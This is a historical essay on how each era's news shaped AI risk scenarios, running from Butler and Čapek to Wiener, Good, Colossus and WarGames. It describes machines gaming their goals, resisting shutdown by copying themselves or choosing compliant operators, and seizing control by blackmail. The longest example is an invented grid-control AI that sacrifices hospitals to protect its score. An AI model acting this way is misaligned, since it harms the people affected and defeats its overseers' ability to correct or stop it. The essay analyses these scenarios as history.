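# How the news of the moment shaped each era's AI risk scenarios

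## How to tell when a scenario leans too heavily on recent news

An AI risk scenario is an account of a possible sequence of events in which artificial intelligence does harm. People have been writing them for about a century, first as plays and novels, and later also as essays, policy papers and forecasts with specific dates. An early one is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". Its robots come to see themselves as superior to their makers and kill them off. Čapek called the play a modern version of the golem legend, the Jewish folk tale of an artificial servant, and described robots as "golem made with factory mass production" (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2023). The legend was centuries old, but mass production was in the news at the time, as Ford had started its moving assembly line in 1913.

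Many later scenarios have the same mix of old fear and fresh detail. The fresh detail can be reasonable, because recent news is evidence, and a forecaster who ignored the past year's events would make worse forecasts. Someone who looked at an assembly line in 1920 and concluded that artificial workers, if they ever came, would come in huge numbers was reasoning well. Sometimes an author did just take fright at a headline and write it into the future, but a match between scenario and headline does not by itself show an error. A scenario leans too heavily on recent news when it gives an event more weight than the event deserves.

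A scenario usually rests on a threat model, which is a statement of who or what could cause harm, how, and to whom. In *R.U.R.*, the threat is that manufactured workers will revolt and harm everyone. The news can influence a story's details without changing its threat model, as when an author needs a rival country and picks whichever one is in the papers.

The suspected fault in scenarios that lean on recent news is recency anchoring, which means giving recent events more weight in a forecast than they deserve as evidence. It plausibly draws on two habits, availability and anchoring. Availability is the habit of judging an event likelier when examples come easily to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in *Availability* (1973) that this usually works, since common things are easier to recall, but that other influences on memory can cause errors. Anchoring, which they described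 in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), is the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting from there, usually too little. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the UN. The median guess was 45% when the wheel showed 65 and 25% when it showed 10 (*Anchoring and Adjustment*, Read the Sequences). In a scenario, a recent event may come to mind first, and the author may then not move far enough away from it.

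### Causes of death, as judged and as reported

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the classic evidence that news coverage and distorted judgment go together. It tested people's judgments about causes of death, a subject with good statistics. The participants, 111 students at the University of Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, saw 106 pairs of causes drawn from a list of 41. For each pair, they chose the more likely cause of death in the United States and estimated how many times more likely it was. They generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some enormous errors. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke, and the students' average answer was that accidents killed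 25 times as many people. The students also ranked tornadoes above asthma, which killed 20 times as many people.

Part of the error was a general tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Beyond that, participants overestimated dramatic causes such as floods, tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes, stroke, asthma and tuberculosis. To find out why, the team went through 184 days of the local newspaper. Nineteen of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, never appeared. Homicide was 23% rarer than suicide but got 9.6 times as many reports.

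Lichtenstein and colleagues also found anchoring when they asked another 74 people to estimate yearly death tolls. They gave each person one roughly correct figure as a guide, either 50,000 motor vehicle deaths or 1,000 electrocutions. The people who saw the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed up in 1979 with a fuller count of newspaper coverage, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They went through alternate months of two newspapers for a year, one from Eugene, Oregon, and the other from New Bedford, Massachusetts. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents and almost 100 times as many as homicide, but accidents got more than three times as many articles as diseases, and homicide got about three times as many. People's estimates of death tolls correlated at about 0.70 with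 the number of deaths reported in the papers. Holding the true death rates constant raised the correlation to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other, meaning that among equally common causes, people gave higher estimates for those with more reported deaths.

News coverage may shape what readers think is important, or editors may print what readers already think is important. Slovic and colleagues note that journalism research has examples of both. Coverage of deaths remains skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage.

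It is less certain how much of this applies to AI scenarios. The participants were judging events that happen every year, so their answers could be checked against statistics, but there are no such statistics for AI catastrophes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same biases operate, perhaps more strongly, where statistics are lacking, as with recombinant DNA research and nuclear waste. They did test whether a warning helps. Students they told about the effects of memory and publicity and asked to resist them did no better than students who had not been warned, so knowing about the bias apparently offers little protection. People who write about AI risk often do know about it, because they have read this research. *Availability*, an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, explains the 1978 study.

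However, field surveys by geographers, which Lichtenstein and colleagues cite, found that people judged hazards such as floods and earthquakes *more* accurately when the last big one was recent. But in 1962, while studying people on flood plains, one of those geographers, Robert Kates, observed that recent floods seemed to set "an upward bound to the size of loss" that people thought worth worrying about (quoted by Slovic and colleagues). People had correctly learned from the last flood that the river floods, but they underestimated how high it could rise. An AI scenario could go wrong in the same way, by describing a real danger but copying the last incident too closely.

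### Four explanations for a match

Suppose a scenario depends on a cyberattack, and its author wrote it a few months after a famous one. At least four things could explain that.

- The attack was good evidence. It exposed a weakness that others could use, and a careful author raised the odds accordingly. The element should then still look sensible after the coverage dies down.
- The author gave the attack too much weight, which is recency anchoring. One sign would be that the element vanishes from the author's later work when the news moves on, though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. (Where forecasts come as numbers, statistical tests can look for revisions that later reverse.)
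- The author used the attack to reach readers or policymakers. The worry rests on other grounds, and the headline is packaging. In that case the author's technical papers or letters may well contain a broader threat model than the published story.
- Readers did the selecting. Twenty authors wrote about twenty dangers that year, and people passed around the one that fitted the news. Slovic and colleagues quote an account of the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA in which "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". No author need have misjudged anything.

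These can all be true of one scenario. Honest overweighting of recent news and deliberate packaging are the hardest to tell apart because they can produce exactly the same text. Only evidence from outside the text can help distinguish them.

### Whether AI fears only mirror their times

Some critics dismiss fears of AI as panic instead of judging each scenario separately. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James A. Lewis calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, after mass famine, overpopulation and peak oil. He traces it to nuclear war and the films that followed 1945, and to a loss of public confidence after the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and defeats in the Middle East. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*,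 similarly call 2023 and early 2024 banner years for AI "technopanics".

If Lewis is right about where the fear comes from, the number of frightened people is weak evidence of danger, since they might have been frightened anyway. The danger could still be real, and judging that requires looking at the machines. Lewis accepts that nuclear war, his main example, posed a real existential threat, even though the fear of it came from the headlines of August 1945. His list of failed alarms includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. He counts it as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years. He may be right about the number, but a pandemic did arrive almost at once, so the warning is an odd item in a list of catastrophes that never occurred. Calculating how often warnings fail would also require counting the ones that came true.

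The literary history is awkward for the mirror theory as well. Despina Kakoudaki, a literature professor whose work American University's *We, Robot* (2014) describes, follows stories of artificial people back to antiquity and cautions against reading each one solely as a product of its period. Szollosy, in *Why haven’t our fears of robots changed in a hundred years?*, holds that the fear has stayed the same since people first dreamt up robots. If so, the news of any given year cannot be producing it, though it may well be choosing the costume. (None of this makes the old fear correct. A story can also last for centuries because it is a good story.)

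### The audit

Sorting out a particular scenario takes six steps.

1. Date the writing. The month of drafting matters more than the month of publication, since a book can come out two years after its author stopped reading the news for it.
2. Split the text into elements, the separable parts such as the rival state, the weapon, the type of AI and the date. An author may have taken one from the newspaper and worked out another from first principles.
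3. Look for the author's own citations of events, in notes, prefaces and interviews. Čapek's remark about the golem and the factory is the sort of thing to hope for.
4. Apply the earlier-appearance check: was the element already in print before the event that seems to explain it? If it was, the event did not create the idea, though it may have made the idea seem more urgent.
5. Score the outcome of each element as right, partly right, wrong or still open. An easy call should earn less credit than a hard one.
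6. List the misses, meaning important developments within the scenario's period that it leaves out or gets wrong.

Listing the misses takes deliberate effort, because people rarely notice what a list leaves out. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how much of the trouble each branch caused. One group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics shown the same shortened diagram estimated 22%, when the figure should have been 44%. A vivid scenario probably makes its readers underestimate what it leaves out in a similar way.

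To see how the audit works, suppose someone wrote this scenario in October 2003. In 2010, an Ohio power company hands control of its grid to a program that learns. The program earns points for every address with working lights, and it learns that cutting off a few hospitals barely lowers its score. When engineers try to shut it down, it copies itself to neighboring utilities, and by nightfall the power is out from Detroit to New York. The scenario's preface mentions "what we all saw in August".

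| Element | News in 2003 | Earlier appearance | By the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout from Ohio to New York | The blackout of August 14, which the preface points to | Yes, in general form: New York went dark in 1965 | Wrong: no repeat |
| Program copies itself between utilities | The Blaster worm, also in August | Yes: John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) | Partly right: Stuxnet, a self-copying program, damaged Iranian centrifuges |
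| Program protects its score at the patients' expense | Nothing obvious | Yes: old tales of wishes granted too literally | Open: no case on a power grid |
| The year 2010 | Nothing obvious | None | Wrong: no utility had handed over its grid |

The August blackout plainly shaped this story by supplying its map. But spreading blackouts, self-copying programs and over-literal servants were all in print by 1975, so "the blackout scared the author into it" claims too much. A narrower criticism holds up. The author modeled the story's blackout on the last real one, much as Kates's flood-plain residents expected the next flood to resemble the last. The scenario's worst miss, which is unrelated to August, is that it contains no saboteur, whereas human saboteurs built Stuxnet and aimed it at a target. Comparing the text with headlines would not have revealed that omission.

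One weakness of this method is that famous scenarios are a biased sample, since people still read them partly because they fitted the news of their day or because something in them came true. Forgotten scenarios might show more recency anchoring or less, and there is no easy way to find out. Another weakness is that any year has thousands of headlines, so a determined auditor looking back will find a match for almost anything. Listing the year's biggest stories before opening the scenario, then counting those it doesn't draw on, partly guards against this. For 2003, the list would include the invasion of Iraq and the SARS epidemic, and the invented scenario reflects neither.

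Some warnings prevent what they describe. Lewis says in the CSIS commentary that the risk from nuclear weapons fell because governments dismantled much of their arsenals. If stories of nuclear war helped bring that about, an auditor who marks them "wrong" is penalizing them for having worked. But anyone whose prediction failed can claim that people heeded it, so it seems fair to credit a warning with prevention only where someone can name the people who acted and show that the warning reached them.

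## The 1950s and 1960s: nuclear war and factory automation

People had written about machines taking over long before anyone built a computer. On June 13, 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter the English writer Samuel Butler had sent under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. Machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat, far faster than any animal had evolved, and their makers kept giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power". He expected that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, well treated but not in charge. He called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

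The letter is at least half a joke (Butler looks forward to a "fertile union between two steam engines"), but it is easy to trace to the news of its time because the title refers to it. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Butler got a copy soon after reaching New Zealand and published a dialogue about it in the same newspaper in late 1862, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of 19th-century ideas about machines and evolution. Darwin's book plainly gave Butler his argument, and it was a good source for one. The letter has also aged well partly because Butler didn't set a date or name an enemy.

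Čapek's *R.U.R.* followed in 1920, after the First World War and the Russian Revolution. In the play, people arm robots against rebellious workers, and governments then buy them as soldiers. When the robots revolt, they address their leaflets to the "robots of the world", much as the *Communist Manifesto* addresses the workers. Čapek's remark about the golem and the factory doesn't mention Russia, so the link to the Revolution is an inference, though the leaflets support it. Butler had described takeover through slow dependence and Čapek through armed revolt, both before computers existed.

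### Turing and Wiener

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion program. Once machines had begun to think, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had expanded on the letter. In another 1951 warning, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought we would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

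The big news stories of 1951 included the Korean War, the Soviet atomic bomb, and the American work on a hydrogen bomb that President Truman had announced in January 1950. Turing's warnings about takeover draw on none of them. The author he credits is a Victorian novelist, and the only new element is the computer itself, which Turing was programming at the University of Manchester. Even the job losses in the talk differ from those in the newspapers, since Turing expected the resistance to come from intellectuals afraid for their own posts.

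Nuclear war appears in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. (Anthony Wiener, who wrote *The Year 2000* with Herman Kahn in 1967, was a different man.) The article argues against the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in.

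Wiener's main evidence was a recent IBM program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to factors like the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the best total. Between games it reviewed its record and worked out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but could no longer predict its play.

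Wiener then imagined a similar program deciding when to push the button in a nuclear war. The program would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. But if a war game's rules for who wins differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "on points" and destroys the nation. People might not notice in time, because the machine works faster than they can follow. Wiener therefore gave the article's most famous advice, that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

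The checkers program that Wiener describes at length came from the news, but his war scenario is harder to trace to specific events. The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union had followed in 1955, so the end of humanity was a reasonable worry. From 1958 the US Air Force ran SAGE, an air-defense system whose enormous computers combined radar reports of approaching aircraft and helped guide interceptors toward them. Wiener wrote that automata which do not learn were "probably already in use" in this field. He may have meant SAGE, but the article names no system.

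A false missile alarm in October 1960 could not have inspired Wiener's essay on push-button war, which he had delivered as a lecture in December 1959 and *Science* had printed in May 1960. On October 5, a new American radar station at Thule, Greenland, detected the moon rising over Norway and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day. The alarm, the first of several like it, fits the subject of Wiener's essay but doesn't cleanly confirm his argument. The radar system misread the sky rather than pursuing the wrong goal, and people had time to overrule it.

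The argument about purposes doesn't depend on the bomb. Wiener also applies it to a bottle factory that maximizes production until the unsold bottles bankrupt its owner, and to old stories about magic that grants wishes literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Since the argument is the same in each case, the war is probably there for illustration. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) had already applied the idea to robots. Lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, recounts how the robots, ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, end up lobotomizing anyone who resists.

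### Good and the missile crisis

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

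The Cold War in general is a safer guess than the Cuban missile crisis as the influence on the paper's opening line about human survival. The paper grew out of two talks, and Good gave the earlier one in Los Angeles in October 1962, the month of the crisis. But it is unclear whether the line was in that talk, or whether the talk came after President Kennedy told the public about the missiles on October 22. Good also mentions no crisis when making the claim, and comes no closer than hoping that machines might solve problems "created by microbes and men". In 1998 he described the line as written during the Cold War, and suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

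The intelligence explosion itself easily passes the earlier-appearance check. Good described it in a 1959 research report, adding that the outcome might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race". Ten years earlier, as lukeprog notes, the mathematician John von Neumann had lectured on machines that build more complex machines, a process that could become "explosive".

Good did take one element, the neural network, from recent news. The perceptron, a simple artificial neural network, had made the newspapers in 1958, and the 1959 report was called *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. In 1965 Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large neural network, learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and be very good with language. That is a fair outline of the language models of the 2020s. It wasn't an easy prediction, because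 research money for neural networks almost disappeared after a critical book in 1969. Good's suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters was less accurate.

Later researchers kept the general arguments. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) credit Wiener with raising the problem of whether the purpose put into a machine is the one we want, and Good with raising the threat from rapid self-improvement. This is evidence that the arguments can be applied outside the period in which they were made, but not that they are correct, since people who worry about AI naturally cite the predecessors who seem most relevant.

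### Jobs and the Triple Revolution

The memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson that March was tied much more closely to the events of its day. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. Their three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Cybernation was their main concern, and they feared it would do harm even if machines never rebelled. Because most people get their income from jobs, those displaced by machines would no longer be able to afford what the machines produced, and poverty would grow in the middle of plenty. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, and to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed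 of automation.

No inference is needed to find the news here. The memorandum refers to the March on Washington of August 1963, and the covering letter praises Johnson's newly announced War on Poverty. The economic case rests on the previous few years:

- Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s, and was about 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers.
- Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average.
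- Of 4.3 million jobs created from 1957 to 1962, private industry had produced only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

The committee concluded that a permanently jobless class was forming and that private employers might soon stop adding significant numbers of jobs. Instead, US unemployment fell from an average of 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, while private employers added around nine million jobs.

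The committee wrote in its memorandum that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending. It wrongly expected that support to weaken, because Johnson had just ordered military cuts and the Pentagon was closing bases. A year later, Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam. The war may have hidden the damage from automation for a while, but it can't account for the growth in US jobs from the 69 million the committee described to more than twice that number by the 2020s.

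This looks like a fairly pure case of recency anchoring, in which the committee treated a few bad years as a permanent trend. The employment figures would be hard to explain as mere presentation, since they are the evidence for the claim. The committee added urgency and statistics to an older worry. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener had predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labor. According to a news report reprinted on the blog Afflictor, he expected the new machines to come into their own in 10 or 20 years, or sooner if there was a war with Russia.

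Readers who already wanted a different economy had good reason to pass the memorandum around, and they may also have helped it spread. *Beyond Automation*, a reply published in the socialist magazine Monthly Review in November 1964, accepted the memorandum's analysis and went further, arguing that capitalism could not resolve the problem at all. The failure of the memorandum's forecast shows that its deadline was wrong. It doesn't show what would happen to jobs if machines could do nearly all of them, because the machines of 1964 couldn't.

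### Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the US government puts a central computer in charge of its nuclear missiles. The machine is inside the Rocky Mountains, built so that "no human being can touch Colossus" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. The two exchange scientific theories too quickly for anyone to follow, and the alarmed governments cut the connection. Each machine then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored, after which the two rule the world together.

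The novel takes place in the 1990s, so most of its elements now have an outcome.

| Element | News before 1966 | Earlier appearance | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer controls the missiles | SAGE (inferred) | Yes: Wiener's push-button machine | Wrong: US presidents kept the launch decision |
| Nobody can switch the system off | Nothing obvious | Yes: the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Wrong for the US arsenal |
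| Machines outgrow people by talking to each other | Nothing obvious | Yes: Turing in 1951 | Open |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis (in the plot) | None likely in this form | Right, but an easy call |
| The Soviet Union is the rival | The whole Cold War | Yes, everywhere | Wrong: it broke up in 1991 |

The clearest sign of when D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* was written is the Washington-Moscow hotline, which the machines tap. The Cuban missile crisis, which led to the hotline, presumably influenced the rest of the plot too, but Jones didn't simply copy it. His computers end the superpowers' rivalry by blackmail rather than start the war that people had feared in 1962.

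Like Jones, a writer named Cade expected competition to push governments into this. In an argument from the same year, quoted by lukeprog, Cade claimed that a nation led by a superior machine would soon dominate the world. Sooner or later some nation would therefore build one, and the others would have to submit or surrender control to machines of their own. The Soviet Union made this argument seem urgent, but the argument can still hold without it as long as nations have rivals.

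### Small computers, chess and language

Almost every dangerous machine in these works is huge and expensive, and the most powerful ones belong to governments. This was a sensible picture of computers at the time. A SAGE computer weighed about 250 tons, and in 1959 Good guessed that a machine able to design its successor might cost $100 million. But this picture led the writers to imagine a machine with one location and one power supply, so they discussed control in terms of switching it off.

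Good saw in 1970 that the switch might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its critics ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", a word that probably wouldn't have been coined before Sputnik and the beatniks. Good was still describing a machine in a building, whereas a program that can copy itself to thousands of other computers has a much simpler defense against being switched off. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, connected its first computers in 1969, and companies began selling personal computers in the 1970s. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads through other people's computers and fakes its own death.

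The idea that people and computers could work more closely together was already in print. Good mentions a colleague's suggestion from 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote a well-known paper in 1960 on how people and computers could think together. These ideas may have stayed out of the era's risk scenarios because they weren't frightening.

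The whole field made a bigger mistake in underestimating the difficulty of ordinary language and perception. Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy of what to learn from old AI forecasts, puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within 10 years, but it took 40. Another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Good guessed 1978 in a 1962 paper, then gave later dates, saying more likely than not by 2000 in the 1965 paper and around 1994, give or take 10 years, in 1970. Wiener was more careful and only reported that friends in the field expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. A computer earned the US master title in 1983, just inside that range.

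The field's own news was about games, and recent success there probably distorted forecasts more than nuclear weapons did. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. Chess has a small board and complete rules, but the meaning of a sentence can depend on almost anything the listener knows about the world. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government canceled its funding for translation projects. Good had expected a neural network to learn meaning much as a child does. This approach was roughly right, but it needed far more computing power and text than anyone had in 1965.

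In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. He deserves some credit for also discussing which jobs people would keep, in a passage that the famous quotations leave out. He expected people to hold their greatest advantage in jobs with rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This quotation, the most extreme of the period, may be false. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

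Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the people quoted. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% said machines would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42% said it would take more than 50.

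## The 1970s and 1980s: false missile alarms and competition with Japan

In the early 1980s, people feared that a faulty or overtrusted computer would start a nuclear war by accident. They also feared that Japan would take the lead in AI and leave the United States poorer and weaker. Both fears drew on front-page news, and both reached the Reagan administration.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to records published by the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government documents declassified. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

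Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

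A failed 46-cent chip caused the next big alarm, on June 3, 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers soon noticed that the satellites and radars had detected nothing and that the command posts were receiving different numbers. On June 6 NORAD ran the system again to find the fault. The error recurred, and the crews started their engines again.

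Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because trained people judged the data at every step. Their report also included a count of the ordinary cases, which the newspapers lacked. From January 1979 through June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about things like stray infrared signals, and 147 about possible threats to North America. They moved up to the next level, which brings in senior commanders, only four times, and they never reached the last level, which brings in the president.

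False signals were far more common than the headlines suggested, and officers had a lot of practice at dismissing them, though mostly when there was no crisis. The National Security Archive summarizes the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the same alarm could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. In September 1985, after news coverage had faded, the GAO testified that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

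The most famous detail is a phone call that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received from his military assistant in the middle of the night. The assistant reported 2,200 incoming missiles, then called back to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to wake Carter. The 2012 collection dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), an article for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 3, 1980.

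### *WarGames* and the White House

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for unreleased computer games accidentally dials into a NORAD computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The military has put this computer in charge of the missiles because human crews hesitated to launch them. NORAD's real screens show the computer's simulated attack, and the computer then tries to win the game with real weapons.

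In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on live screens, and the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, probably took the idea from there. But according to EncycloReader's *WarGames*, their first idea was about a brilliant scientist and a delinquent boy who might succeed him, and it involved no hacking. They got the idea of hacking from people they met during their research, including Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded think tank. In 1980 they asked Ware whether an outsider could really dial into a military computer. Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software, told them that officers who wanted to work from home on weekends left a line open.

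Ware had been warning about this since 1967, when he gave a paper on the dangers of connecting computers to shared networks. Wiener had described a missile computer that takes its war game too seriously even earlier, in 1960. The hacker was the film's newest element, and in this case the film preceded the news. The FBI's investigation of the 414s, a group of young Milwaukee hackers who had broken into computers at Los Alamos and elsewhere, made headlines that August, two months after the premiere.

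According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983. Four days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, he described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey came back a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications. Kaplan (2016) names its main author as Donald Latham, the Pentagon official Vessey had taken Reagan's question to.

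Documents from the time suggest that the film played a smaller part in changing policy than it appears to have, although the chain of named people is unusually good evidence of its influence. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), doesn't mention the film and is mostly about foreign spies intercepting messages and getting into computers. It orders agencies to continue work begun under an earlier directive, PD-24, from the Carter administration. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes an even earlier order, from the Ford administration, that responded to Soviet eavesdropping on American companies.

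The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, gained the most from NSDD-145. The NSA's official history attributes the directive to Soviet interception, security problems at the Moscow embassy, worries about computer break-ins and a group of White House staff who pushed hard for it. It also lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring, which can't have been a cause because it happened in 1985, after the directive. An internal NSA memo quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* says more bluntly that the agency "engineered" the directive.

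Reagan's question probably sped up work that officials already wanted to do and gave Latham a president who was interested, but the film seems to have contributed little to the policy's content. The policy did not last in its original form, because Congress took civilian computer security away from the NSA in 1987. Parkes knew none of this until Kaplan interviewed him decades later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* overstates the film's effect when its subtitle thanks the star for "the lack of accidental nuclear wars", since the directive was about eavesdropping.

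### *The Terminator* and the software critics

In *The Terminator*, released in October 1984, a defense network called Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat, and starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. The director, James Cameron, has traced the film to a fever dream about a metal skeleton coming out of a fire, an image unrelated to NORAD. The story of military computers turning on everyone was already familiar from *Colossus* and from Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). The new element was the machine's reach, since Skynet is "hooked into everything", whereas Colossus sits inside a mountain.

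Computer scientists had a more mundane and better-founded worry, that ordinary software would fail at a critical moment. In October 1981 some of them began discussing it over the message system at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, and in 1982 they founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*. The false alarms were their strongest evidence. Borning (1987), an article by a CPSR member, starts from the NORAD incidents and examines whether a computer failure could set off a war, and whether any country should launch missiles based on a warning alone. Herbert York, a former weapons-lab director, had raised the danger of false alarms under such a policy in 1969, before the incidents, according to Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*.

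David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, made the best technical argument of the period. In March 1983 Reagan had called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", soon nicknamed Star Wars. Parnas joined a panel on the computing it would need, then resigned in June 1985 and published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

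Parnas first explained why software is less reliable than bridges or engines. In most older engineering, a small change in conditions produces a small change in behavior, so an engineer who tests a few cases can trust the ones in between. But a program has an enormous number of separate states, and one unforeseen combination of inputs can make it do something completely different. Nobody can test all the combinations, so in practice programmers make software dependable by using it and repairing it when it fails.

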